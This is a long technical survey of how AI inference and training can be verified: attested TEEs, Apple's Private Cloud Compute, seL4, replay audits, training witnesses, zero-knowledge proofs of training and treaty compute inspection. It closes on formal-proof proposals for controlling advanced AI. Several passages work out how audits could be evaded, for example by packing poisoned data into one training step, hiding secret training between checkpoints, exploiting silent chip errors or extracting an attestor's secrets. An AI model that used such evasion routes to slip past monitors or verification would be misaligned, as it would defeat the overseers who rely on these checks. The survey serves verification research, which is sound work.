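The signature would mean little if the owner could alter the program afterward. Attestation therefore normally comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area that shields a running program from the rest of the machine. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single program. Newer ones, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Ordinary software runs in the virtual machine with few changes, but its operating system becomes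 part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

### One request, from boot to answer

Suppose a clinic wants to send a patient's notes to a language model in a protected virtual machine at a cloud company.

The process begins with a measured boot, before the clinic connects. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes by even one bit. As the virtual machine starts, the system measures each piece of software before running it, and combines the result with the value already in a special register:

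new value = H(old value, H(next piece))

H is the hash function. The final value depends on the firmware, the operating-system kernel and the inference program, and on the order in which they load. A malicious kernel can take any action once it runs, but its hash is already included in the register's value. To restore the value an honest kernel would have produced, it would have to break the hash function.

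The clinic's software then sends a fresh random number and asks for a report. The report contains the register's value, the version of the chip's own firmware, the clinic's random number and a public key that the virtual machine has just created. The hardware signs all this with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report. The public key stops the operator from forwarding a genuine report from a machine running the expected software to get the clinic to encrypt its notes for a machine running something else.

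The clinic's software checks the signature and the random number, and compares the register's value with the fingerprint the developer published. If all three checks pass, it encrypts the notes with the public key in the report. Only the protected virtual machine has the private key that can decrypt them.

The model's weights also arrive encrypted, because their owner doesn't want the cloud company to copy them. In the process described in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the virtual machine sends its signed report to a key server, which checks the report and returns the weights' key, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read it. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights and the notes, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the clinic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider methods that compute on data without decrypting it too slow for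 large models.

A published fingerprint is just a number until somebody connects it to source code, which reproducible builds allow anyone to do.

### Including the GPU

A GPU has its own memory and firmware, so a report about the virtual machine doesn't cover it. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode with its own certified key and signed report. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) says that a program that runs as the virtual machine boots should fetch the GPU's report, so that the client can receive both reports together. The processor and the GPU also encrypt the traffic between them, so anyone who taps the connection sees only scrambled data. The GPU must also turn off its debugging tools and performance counters, which could reveal what it is working on.

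Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two other arrangements. In the first, the client encrypts data directly for the GPU, so the CPU only forwards it and doesn't need a TEE. In the second, engineers reserve a GPU that has no confidential mode for the protected virtual machine. The data then crosses to the GPU unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't fully secure.

The biggest models run on many GPUs joined by fast links. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of those links out of their paper, which is a large omission for a developer of frontier models.

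Google has begun to offer the same kind of protection for its own AI chips. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google paired its first confidential TPU with AMD processors in November 2026. It probably did so because its audited software for confidential computing didn't run on its own Axion processors.

### Anthropic's reference design

The paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company, considers a model owner, a customer and a cloud company that don't trust one another. The program inside the protected area is a general-purpose loader that accepts encrypted weights and prompts, runs the model and does nothing else with them. The loader contains no secrets and needn't change when the model does, so it would be practical for inspectors to study it closely.

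The loader, however, runs alongside other software that could endanger the protected area. The paper's list includes the Linux kernel, Docker (a tool for packaging programs) and PyTorch or TensorFlow. A flaw in any of them could expose the weights or the prompts, so the TCB would still contain millions of lines of code even if the loader had only a few thousand.

The parties must also trust the chipmakers' signing keys, the hardware that isolates the virtual machine, the GPU's firmware and driver, and the tools that built the loader. The key server needs particular care. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient option, but an intruder who took over the model owner's administrator account could edit the access rules and decrypt the weights. The owner can instead run a key server on its own machine or inside the TEE. A RAND report on protecting weights in effect requires a key server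 inside the TEE for models that governments might try to steal.

The design leaves open who can read the loader's source code. If only the model's owner and the cloud company share it, the customer has to trust their account of what it does. The alternative is to make it open source. In both cases, a party that didn't build the loader should be able to rebuild it and compare the two builds, since whoever controls the build could add a leak.

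The June 2025 paper sets out principles and doesn't describe a running service, so it isn't evidence of how Anthropic serves Claude in 2026.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses a similar design in Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that need a bigger model than an iPhone or Mac can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the system in 2024, describes servers with Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system based on iOS and macOS. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, so administrators cannot easily look at users' data. Each restart replaces the keys that encrypt the server's data storage, which makes anything left there unreadable.

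Apple publishes the fingerprint of every software release in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry without detection. A user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested fingerprints appear in the log. If Apple wanted to run a version that spied on one person, it would have to list that version in the log, where anyone could see it.

An attacker might instead tamper with a single server and try to steer a particular person's requests to it. To prevent this, an outside company relays the requests and hides the sender's IP address, and the equipment that assigns requests to servers receives nothing that identifies the sender.

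Researchers can download the software images, run them in a simulated server on a Mac and compare them with the log. Apple promised to publish each image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it, so a phone may rely on software that no outsider has examined yet. But the log entry commits Apple to the exact image, so researchers could expose a malicious version afterwards. Because Apple releases only part of the source code, researchers mostly have to study machine code and can't rebuild the whole image.

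In the original system, users trust Apple for nearly everything, including the chips, the operating system and the certificates that identify genuine servers. Apple takes detailed images of the components before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks at the data centre. Apple (2026) published Ernst & Young's report examining the company's claims about its controls over this process for the year to April 2026. Such an audit is useful evidence about Apple's procedures, but it can't show that a chip has no hidden flaw.

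In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would also run in Google's data centres. The new servers use Intel processors with TDX, Google's Titan security chip and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept. Google Cloud says the host software, which runs outside the protected virtual machine, is open source and was developed jointly with Apple.

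Apple includes this host software in the trusted computing base, along with the firmware, the operating system inside the virtual machine and the applications. Many descriptions of confidential computing leave the host out, because the hardware is supposed to protect the virtual machine from it. Apple's list is longer but more realistic if the hardware's protection might fail. In June, Apple said it would phase in all the protections over the summer, and promised an updated security guide later in the year.

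### Genuine software with bugs

Attestation identifies software but does not show that it is correct. A faulty Lean specification let the checking program accept a wrong matrix, but a TEE would still attest to that program just as it would to a correct one, and every signature and fingerprint would match.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute has had flaws too. In August 2026 Apple paid $150,000 to a researcher who had found one (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*). Apple had published the system's software images and offered rewards for finding flaws, which gave outsiders the means and a reason to look.

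Old software is a related problem, because a version of a protected program with a known flaw can still produce genuine reports after developers release a new one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore stress that the key server must stop releasing keys to the old version.

The fingerprint can also leave out settings that affect what a program does. Gloria Z points to an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security company Trail of Bits, whose auditors were especially concerned about such settings. For example, if a program reads a "save prompts" setting from an unmeasured file, the operator can turn it on without changing the fingerprint.

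### Tracking which model wrote the answer

A launch measurement also can't show what happens after launch. Suppose a company loads a large model and a cheaper small one into the same protected virtual machine. A customer who pays for the large model receives a valid report listing both and can't tell which model produced the answer.

*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this with a system called EVOLVE. Its modified compiler redirects a program's memory writes through a small monitor, except for writes to temporary local variables. It also redirects calls whose destination is determined at run time.

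The monitor has a table of the addresses that each model's code occupies. Say the large model's code occupies addresses 1000 to 1999 and the small one's 2000 to 2499. If the customer has asked for the large model, the monitor lets an instruction at address a write the answer only if

1000 ≤ a < 2000

An instruction at 2100 belongs to the small model, so the monitor blocks the write and changes a flag from 1 to 0. Code that both models share counts as part of the requested model while it runs. The four flags record that the requested model started, that it finished, that no forbidden write occurred and that no forbidden call did. The monitor ties the flags, the input and the answer to the hardware's signed report. The customer accepts the answer only if all four flags are 1.

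Chantasantitam and colleagues verified the monitor's basic checks, such as the address comparison, in F\*, a proof-oriented language. They did not verify the rest of the monitor, so users must trust that code as well as the F\* tools and a C compiler. The monitor is small, adding 10.9 KB to firmware of 221.5 KB.

On average, requests took 1.07 times as long with EVOLVE for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. In the worst case, they took 3.73 times as long. Most of the added time comes from the monitored writes, at about half a microsecond each. That is tolerable for the test models, the largest of which took up 29 MB, but a billion such writes would add more than eight minutes.

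EVOLVE also can't monitor what a GPU writes to its own memory. It runs programs directly on the firmware, without the operating-system kernel that NVIDIA's driver needs. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave both problems to future work, so customers can't yet use EVOLVE to find out which large language model answered them.

### seL4, a kernel with a proof

If a GPU driver needs an operating-system kernel, a formally verified one would help. The best-known example is seL4, whose first proofs took about 20 person-years.

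Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, finished the first proof in 2009, using Isabelle. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. It is small because it is a microkernel, which only divides up memory and processor time, passes messages between programs and controls who may access what. File systems, network software and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. If one crashes or turns malicious, the kernel can confine the damage.

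The main theorem has the same form as Leroy's weaker property for compilers. If K is the kernel's C code and A is its specification, then for every behaviour B

K ⇓ B ⇒ A ⇓ B

The C code does only what the specification allows, so the kernel never crashes, reads past the end of an array or loops forever, provided the proof's assumptions hold. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144.

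The 2009 specification left some of the kernel's behavior open. For example, it allowed the kernel to run any program that was ready. The C code chose programs by priority, but the theorem would also have held for code that ignored priorities.

The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, about 1,200 lines of boot code, the hardware, and the kernel's cache management were all correct. Later work removed some of these assumptions and strengthened the theorem. In 2011, researchers proved that seL4 stops programs from changing data they have no permission to change, and in 2013 they proved a similar result about reading data. That year another team, including Magnus Myreen of the CakeML project, used translation validation to check the compiled kernel against its C code, which removed GCC from the TCB for the 32-bit Arm version.

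The proofs assume that the boot code and the hardware work correctly, and they don't rule out leaks through timing. They also assume that no untrusted device writes directly to memory, but GPUs do this constantly. Processors have a unit that can restrict such writes, but that unit and the code that configures it would then be part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

In 2022, Google researchers announced KataOS, an operating system built on seL4 for small devices that run machine-learning programs. Running a frontier model on seL4 would be much harder because NVIDIA doesn't make an seL4 driver. Engineers could run Linux and NVIDIA's Linux driver in a virtual machine on top of seL4, and keep a small key-handling program in a separate compartment. seL4 would then protect the keys from a flaw in Linux, but not the prompts, because Linux and the driver would still handle them.

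### The system software in today's TEEs

Most of the protected virtual machines that serve large models today run Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. Most of that code is drivers that a given machine never loads, and careful designers remove what they can. According to Gloria Z, the usual advice is to build an image containing only the kernel, a start-up program and the application. Even a stripped-down Linux is far larger than seL4, and neither it nor Apple's cut-down operating system has a proof comparable to seL4's.

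Some of the software that enforces the isolation is small enough to verify. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a formal verification of the monitor that manages protected virtual machines on Arm processors. A verified monitor would help keep other software on the machine out of a protected virtual machine, but it wouldn't stop a faulty program inside from leaking data.

Engineers often deal with faulty programs by adding another layer of isolation. Ghosn, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe an AI service with three layers in *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation*. AMD's hardware protects the virtual machine from the cloud company, a monitor inside the virtual machine protects users' keys from the operating system, and a sandbox stops the model's software from leaking prompts. Each layer adds trusted code, and no single attestation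 report covers all three.

Ghosn and colleagues replace the layers with one monitor, Tyche, based partly on ideas from microkernels. A program that controls a block of memory can "carve" out a part for another program and lose access to it, or "alias" a part so that both can use it. Tyche records each of these steps. Its signed report can therefore show that the model's software has memory nobody else can read, and that it can communicate only with the user's virtual machine. Language-model inference ran about 2% slower under Tyche than on ordinary Linux. Tyche is a research prototype and relies on the hardware being sound, but it shows that a small isolation layer need not cause much slowdown.

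### When the hardware's protection fails

Researchers have repeatedly broken the guarantees of commercial TEEs.

Intel and AMD have fixed many of the flaws that software alone could exploit. They have generally answered reports of physical attacks by saying that their TEEs don't promise protection against someone with access to the hardware. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, aims only to make getting at protected data "not an economically or logically viable attack", as quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

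Apple plans for physical attackers and says it doesn't rely solely on confidential computing. In Google's data centres, it keeps an append-only, public-style ledger of the hardware in the system. For components that could leak users' data, attestation depends on at least two signing authorities from independent companies. An attacker who stole one company's keys would still need the other's, just as an attacker would have to subvert both compilers to defeat Wheeler's double-compiling. This is better than declaring such attacks out of scope, although outsiders will need the promised technical details to judge it.

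### Attestation for AI governance

A government or treaty inspector might use attestation to check that an AI company follows agreed rules. Gloria Z assessed this idea during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. (The institute published the assessment but doesn't necessarily share its conclusions.)

Attested inference could let inspectors enforce rules without reading anyone's conversations. They would examine the inference software once, confirm that it passes every prompt through a safety filter and logs the computing power it uses, and then check by attestation that the company's machines run that software.

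But a report covers only one virtual machine. The company could start a second one on the same hardware, with no filter or log. Gloria Z estimates what an undeclared 1% of a data centre could do. If the data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1% of them can perform 10¹⁷ a second. At that rate, it takes 10⁷ seconds, or a little under four months, to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in the institute's proposed treaty. Inspectors would therefore also need other evidence, such as power measurements, surprise challenges to individual GPUs and repeats of randomly chosen computations. They would need separate evidence of how a company trained its model, because attested inference reveals little about that.

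The manufacturers' keys are a harder problem, because anyone who controls them can sign a valid report for any software, even without the chip. A country is unlikely to accept reports that depend entirely on companies in a rival country. Gloria Z considers this the biggest unsettled question, and names the difficulty of inspecting hardware as the main obstacle overall. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan would help, but inspectors would also have to confirm that the factory built the chip as designed.

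Gloria Z is nevertheless optimistic, partly because companies already have commercial reasons to improve their TEEs. That argument is convincing for protection against a curious cloud administrator, which customers will pay for. It is weaker for treaties, because few customers need a chip that can withstand a government with its own laboratory and months of physical access. Gloria Z acknowledges that companies gain little by building one.

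## Verifying a training run by commitments, replay and cryptographic proof

An inspector can't work out how a company trained a model from the finished weights, and can't simply repeat the training, because a frontier run can cost around $100 million. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) tried attestation, using a security chip to sign fingerprints of the software, the data and the resulting weights. Their system was an unaudited proof of concept for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and it relied on the chip and all the measured software. Later researchers have tried to check the computation itself.

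### Replaying a random sample

A training run is a long series of steps, each of which takes the current state and a batch of data and produces the next state. An inspector with the two states and the batch can repeat that step and compare the result with the second state. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, point out that the weights alone aren't enough to repeat a step. The state also includes the optimiser's running averages, the learning-rate schedule, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator.

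The company must commit to every state and batch before it learns which steps the inspector will pick. Suppose the inspector then replays each step with probability p, independently of the others, and k steps are false. If a replay always exposes a false step, all of them escape with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ

If the verifier checks each step with probability p = 1%, it will miss all of 100 false steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and all of 500 with probability about 0.7%. It would almost certainly catch a company that skipped every tenth step to save money, but it would miss a single false step 99% of the time.

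One false step can matter a great deal. Suppose a model has one weight, and each training step adds the number in the batch to it. Starting from 10, the batches 3, 4 and 5 should give 13, 17 and 22. If the trainer secretly adds 40 instead of 4, the recorded weights will be 13, 53 and 58. The last step is correct, since 53 + 5 is 58, so only a replay of the middle step reveals the cheating. A company could fit a month of secret training between two recorded states, and it would count as one false step in the formula.

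A month of secret training would probably leave an unusually large jump in the weights, so it makes sense to check unusual steps more closely. Xia and colleagues identify these steps using two numbers from the company's own records, the change in the loss and the size of the weight update. They use some of the checks on the most unusual steps and assign the rest at random. In fine-tuning runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the unusual group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

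For an audit with a 90% chance of picking a false step on a smaller model, this cut the time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of learning-rate cheating but increased it by 38% for skipped updates. Xia and colleagues chose the number of checks using the locations of the false steps, which a real inspector wouldn't know.

Storing every state of a large model takes a lot of space, so companies would probably keep only occasional checkpoints. If they kept one every 50 steps, an inspector who wanted to check step 140 would have to start from step 100 and replay 40 steps. On average, each check would take about 25 steps, so checking 1% of the run could mean repeating a quarter of it. (The extra work isn't wasted, because it also exposes false steps along the way.)

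### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid most of this overhead by replaying steps on the trainer's own computers during training, while the states are still available. They want researchers to be able to show what data a model was trained on, and in particular that the data didn't include the test questions.

At every training step, a program running beside the training code records fingerprints of the batch, and of the weights and optimiser state before and after the step. The program then computes a random-looking number from this record, the earlier records and a secret. If the number falls in the lowest 1% of its range, the program replays the step and records the result. A trainer therefore has to decide whether to cheat on a step before finding out whether it will be replayed.

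Each record includes a signature and a hash of the previous record. The program uses each signing key once and then replaces it, so nobody can later change or remove a record without breaking the chain. Without running any training steps, the verifier checks the signatures and confirms that each step starts where the last one ended and that the final model matches the chain.

The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick to compute, because the program needs it at every step. Liu and Sharma multiply each matrix of weights by a fixed, much narrower random matrix, and call the result a sketch. Suppose the sketch of a row of weights (a, b, c) is (a + 2b + 2c)/3. The row (3, 6, 9) then has a sketch of 11, and changing the 6 to 5 lowers it to about 10.3. To keep it at 11, a cheater has to change at least two weights, for instance to (5, 5, 9). In general, to keep a sketch with l columns unchanged,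 a cheater has to change at least l + 1 weights in some row.

For the data, the program stores an ordinary hash of each batch and a separate hash of every short run of consecutive words. Anyone can later hash a test question and look for that hash in the chain. This finds only exact copies, because a reworded question would have a different hash.

A trainer might also hide data inside the training program. To detect this, the system saves the compiled program for a training step, which must be self-contained, and measures its size. A program that contained a large set of test answers would be suspiciously big.

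Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. In a short test run, the loss was identical to the last bit with and without the system. With 1% of steps replayed, the system almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient to poison a model.

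Those tests spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, which produces many false steps. Liu and Sharma cite research that found the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly grows with model size. One batch in a large run holds thousands of documents, so an attacker might fit all the poisoned ones into one step and escape detection 99% of the time. The tests don't show whether poison concentrated in one step would still work.

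The 1% figure also assumes that a replay always exposes a false step. This system's replay compares the optimiser's state in full, but the weights only through the sketch and one randomly chosen weight. Suppose a cheater alters 100 of 2 billion weights without changing the sketch or the optimiser's state. A replay happens only 1% of the time and has a 100 in 2 billion chance of picking an altered weight, so the chance of detection is 1 in 2 billion. The formal guarantee is far weaker than the test results because it has to allow for such cases.

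Ordinary cheating, such as training on a different batch, also changes the optimiser's state, so the 1% figure is reasonable for such cases. Liu and Sharma also tried to exploit the sketch's blind spot in a 100-million-parameter model, but found no change that the sketch missed and that meaningfully altered the model's output.

A cheater who gets caught could try again. Liu and Sharma estimate that it would take 100 full training runs on average to escape detection this way. That seems too high for moderate cheating, because a run with 100 false steps escapes 37% of the time, so the cheater would need fewer than three attempts on average. The verifier therefore has to register every run in advance and count abandoned runs as failures, as Liu and Sharma's protocol requires.

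### The attestor on the trainer's machine

All of this depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own computer. A dishonest trainer who could extract the program's secrets could predict which steps it would replay, or sign a chain of records for a run that never happened.

Liu and Sharma describe two ways to protect their attestor, the small part of the program that holds the secrets. The stricter one is to run it in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), software that runs a program and produces a short proof that it ran correctly. This is slow, so their practical version uses white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that its owner supposedly can't find the keys inside. They explicitly assume that a trainer can't forge, copy or modify the attestor.

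That is a strong assumption, because a determined attacker can study the program for as long as they like. Cryptographers broke the best-known early white-box design, from 2002, within about two years. The attestor here may be better, but there is little evidence for that. Liu and Sharma had no professional security audit. They gave the software to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a false but valid record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours.

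Some of the checking code also runs in the same Python process as the trainer's code, which could try to modify it. The developers added several defences, which they call "best-effort", but running this checking code in a separate process, as in Lean's procedure for suspicious proofs, would be safer.

Liu and Sharma built a public leaderboard of research models, where this is a big improvement on trusting researchers' claims. An inspector checking a government's claims would need something stronger.

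### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a secret program on the trainer's machine. The company would prove a statement such as "I know weights and data that match these commitments and produce this result", and the inspector would check a short proof without seeing the weights or the data.

Researchers have built cryptographic proofs for parts of the problem. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers LoRA fine-tuning, including the backward pass. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Proving one step for a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 250 seconds on an A100 GPU, so proving 100,000 steps would take about 290 days on one GPU.

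*zkLLMPoT* (2026) is faster because it proves only how the finished model scores on test texts. The trainer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts, then proves the scores. The reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, and checking takes under half a second. The proof leaves out the backward pass and the optimiser, so it provides evidence of what the model can do but little evidence of how the company trained it.

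*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a system for verifying whole training runs. Before training, the company commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a description of one training step. During training, it commits to six arrays of numbers in every layer at every step. A device controlled by the inspector also hashes the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to fabricate a run.

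The commitments are Merkle trees, which hash pieces of data in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, is left. To show that one number belongs to an array of a billion, the company needs to reveal only about 30 hashes along the way to the root.

Later the inspector picks a step, an array and some random entries in it. The company repeats the computation on its GPUs and gives the intermediate numbers to a zkVM as "hints". Without repeating the whole step, the zkVM proves that the hints match the commitments and that each chosen entry follows from its inputs, including the rounding. Earlier systems proved the computation for a version of the model that used whole-number arithmetic, which can give slightly different results from the GPU's.

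By sampling 4,605 entries at random, the inspector is nearly certain to detect an array in which 1% of the entries are wrong, since the chance of missing every wrong entry is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. But one matrix in the paper's example has about 33.6 million entries, and if only one were wrong, a sample of that size would include it only 0.014% of the time. Freivalds' check would be much better at detecting a single wrong entry, but rounding interferes with it, and finding a version that tolerates rounding is the first of the paper's 13 open problems.

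The system would produce three kinds of proof. The first, produced at the start, shows that the declared program can run a step on data the inspector has chosen. The second covers sampled steps during the run. The third enforces limits that the company accepted in advance. For example, each step's proof could add the step's operations to a running total and fail if the total exceeded a legal threshold.

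For Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project that training would cost about 2% to 10% more. They estimate that 1,024 GPUs could prove one complete step in about seven hours for $14,000. Many small checks plus ten complete steps would cost about $326,000, or about 0.3% of a $100 million training budget.

Most of these figures are calculations. The team's main measurement was the overhead of making training repeatable, for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the full backward pass of a language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. The team calls this the riskiest part of its plan because failure could force a redesign. It estimates that a deployable proof of concept will take 36 months. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which frontier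 developers use heavily. The word "possible" in the paper's title is best read as a well-argued prediction.

### The OpenVM flaw

If the plan worked, the inspector's TCB would be small, consisting mainly of a public checking program, a few definitions of arithmetic and the zkVM. But a mistake in any of these could invalidate the verification.

*AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, July 2026) described such a mistake in a library for OpenVM, a widely used zkVM. The library checks equations involving pairings, a mathematical tool behind many digital signatures and short proofs. Checking these equations directly is slow, so the library used a hint from the prover to speed up the check. The hint was only valid if it belonged to a particular set of numbers, but the library did not check that it did. A dishonest prover could therefore make any false equation pass by choosing a suitable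 hint.

As a simpler example, suppose a program tests whether a number is composite by taking two factors from the prover as a hint and multiplying them. For 91, the prover supplies 7 and 13. If the programmer forgets to exclude 1 as a factor, the prover can supply 1 and 97, and the program will accept the prime number 97 as composite. A zkVM would then produce a valid proof that the program had accepted 97.

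OpenVM's proving system worked correctly, but anyone who relied on the faulty library could still have accepted a forged signature or proof. Most of CompCert's bugs were also in the code around the proved part. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a different zkVM, RISC Zero, as their example, so the OpenVM flaw doesn't directly affect their design. But their checking program also depends on hints from the party being inspected, and one missing check could have the same effect.

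OpenVM's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.6.0. Chaliasos and Pham found it with an AI auditing system built by their company. General-purpose AI models with simpler instructions had found nothing exploitable, and the specialised system needed more than nine and a half hours. The eight-hour test of the attestor in Training Witnesses seems short by comparison.

### Low-trust compute verification

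Rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's chips. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes relying instead on simple devices that hash data, compare results and control what information leaves a building. Each side has to trust only its own devices and shared parts such as optical fibre splitters, which contain no logic and which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

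Suppose country A inspects a data centre in country B. A's device copies the traffic going in and out of a group of AI servers, and sends A only hashes. A splitter gives B a copy of everything the device sends. B recomputes the hashes, so it would notice if the device also sent secrets.

Later, A picks some of the hashes at random. B puts the matching data into a sealed computer system inside its own data centre, where A, B and a third party each have a small trusted computer. The trusted computers confirm that the data match the hashes, then have ordinary GPUs repeat the computation.

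The GPUs can be untrusted because the small computers don't send them B's claimed answer, which a corrupted GPU could return without doing the work. The three small computers compare the GPUs' answer with B's claim, and a verdict leaves the system only if all three reach the same one. Cankaya would replace the sealed system with zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical.

The inspectors don't need to repeat many computations. If they check 3,000 chosen at random and find no mismatch, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all the computations were false, however many there were. Cankaya cites TrustGuard as a precedent for the simple devices. It is a research system in which a small chip checks a processor's work before releasing any output. Its design took only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

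The proposal is a working draft, and nobody has built the whole system. It needs guards, cameras and shielding to stop data from leaving by another route. It covers only data centres that the inspectors know about, so a country could train a model in a secret one. Cankaya agrees that this problem is very important but leaves it to other work.

### Nondeterminism, cost and false alarms

One reader objected that exact replay is much harder than the proposal suggests. Every library, GPU kernel and communication routine has to behave identically each time, and a single exception breaks the match. Much of this software is closed, and any update could introduce a new difference. The reader expected the restrictions to slow harmless work too, giving companies a reason to move to unmonitored machines.

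Cankaya replied that inference normally gives repeatable results already, as long as the conditions stay the same. Differences arise mainly when threads race to add numbers to the same total, and good software can avoid that. The inspector also needs to know the order of the additions, which depends on details the company can record, such as the batch size. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* supports this with tests of two common inference programs, neither of which needed settings that slow it down.

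The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones and there is supposedly no way to check a sample with little computation. The other work on replay partly answers this objection. Xia and colleagues started from saved states and exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that making training repeatable slowed their 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2%, depending on text length.

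Frontier runs would be harder to verify. When Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues made the communication for tensor parallelism repeatable, it lost 64% to 89% of its speed. They think a custom routine could avoid this, but haven't built one. Saving the weights of Llama 3.1 405B at each of 100,000 steps would also take 81 petabytes of storage, even without the optimiser's state. Cankaya suggests verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

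Even with perfectly repeatable software, chips sometimes make silent errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would contain roughly 100 to 1,000 of them. If each affected a different step, an inspector who replayed 1% of the steps would find between one and ten mismatches in an honest run. The inspector would therefore have to tolerate a few mismatches, which a dishonest company could exploit. If it falsified 500 steps, the replay would turn up about five mismatches. The company would almost certainly be caught if a single mismatch counted as proof of cheating, but an inspector who expected up to ten might attribute all five to faulty chips.

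## The dispute over how much formal proof can assure

An inspector who could replay every step of a training run and explain every mismatch would know how the company had trained the model, but not whether the model gives safe advice. Some researchers think proofs could cover the model's safety as well, and that a proof checker of a few hundred lines could protect people even from machines far more intelligent than they are. Critics reply that proofs are about mathematical objects, while the dangers are in the physical world.

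### Why nobody has to trust the prover

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest case for formal proof in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that it is the only reliable way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can.

They start from the difference between finding a proof and checking one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding the right one can take an enormous search. A checker only has to go through the finished proof line by line. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof system Metamath that has 300 lines of Python and can handle any proof in standard set theory. It doesn't matter whether the proof came from a careful mathematician or a hostile superintelligence, because no amount of intelligence makes a false statement provable. (Intelligence does help with finding bugs in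 the checker, as Lean's developers learned in 2026, so the checker should be short.)

In their plan, AI may write the programs and the proofs but not the checker, and people stay in charge of the specification. Each program would carry a proof that it meets its specification, an idea George Necula proposed in the 1990s, and the hardware would not run a program without such a proof. If a terrorist group tried to use AI to make and spread a virus, the design software, the GPUs, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each work only after checking a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any of those stages.

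Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI because of Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that every statement true in all models has a proof. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find. This argument is sound for an exactly stated property of an exactly described machine, but the proof could be far too long to use, since a single gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states. The argument also doesn't cover properties like "harmless to people", which depend on the world outside the computer's memory.

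### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a more careful version. A guaranteed safe system needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then either proves that the AI meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it violates it.

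For example, suppose an AI controls the pump of a 100-litre water tank. In the world model, people draw between 2 and 5 litres a minute, and the pump adds 10 litres in any minute when it is on. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. The AI proposes to run the pump whenever a minute starts with less than 80 litres in the tank. A minute that starts below 80 litres then ends below 80 + 10 − 2 = 88 litres. If the tank has 80 litres or more, the pump stays off and the level falls by at least 2. A tank that starts below 88 litres is therefore below 88 at the end of every minute. A checker can confirm this without knowing how the AI found the rule.

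The AI could also be a neural network that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to check an AI's outputs instead of the AI itself. In the example, a simple gatekeeper could block any request to run the pump when the tank holds more than 90 litres. This applies CompCert's method for register allocation to actions in the world.

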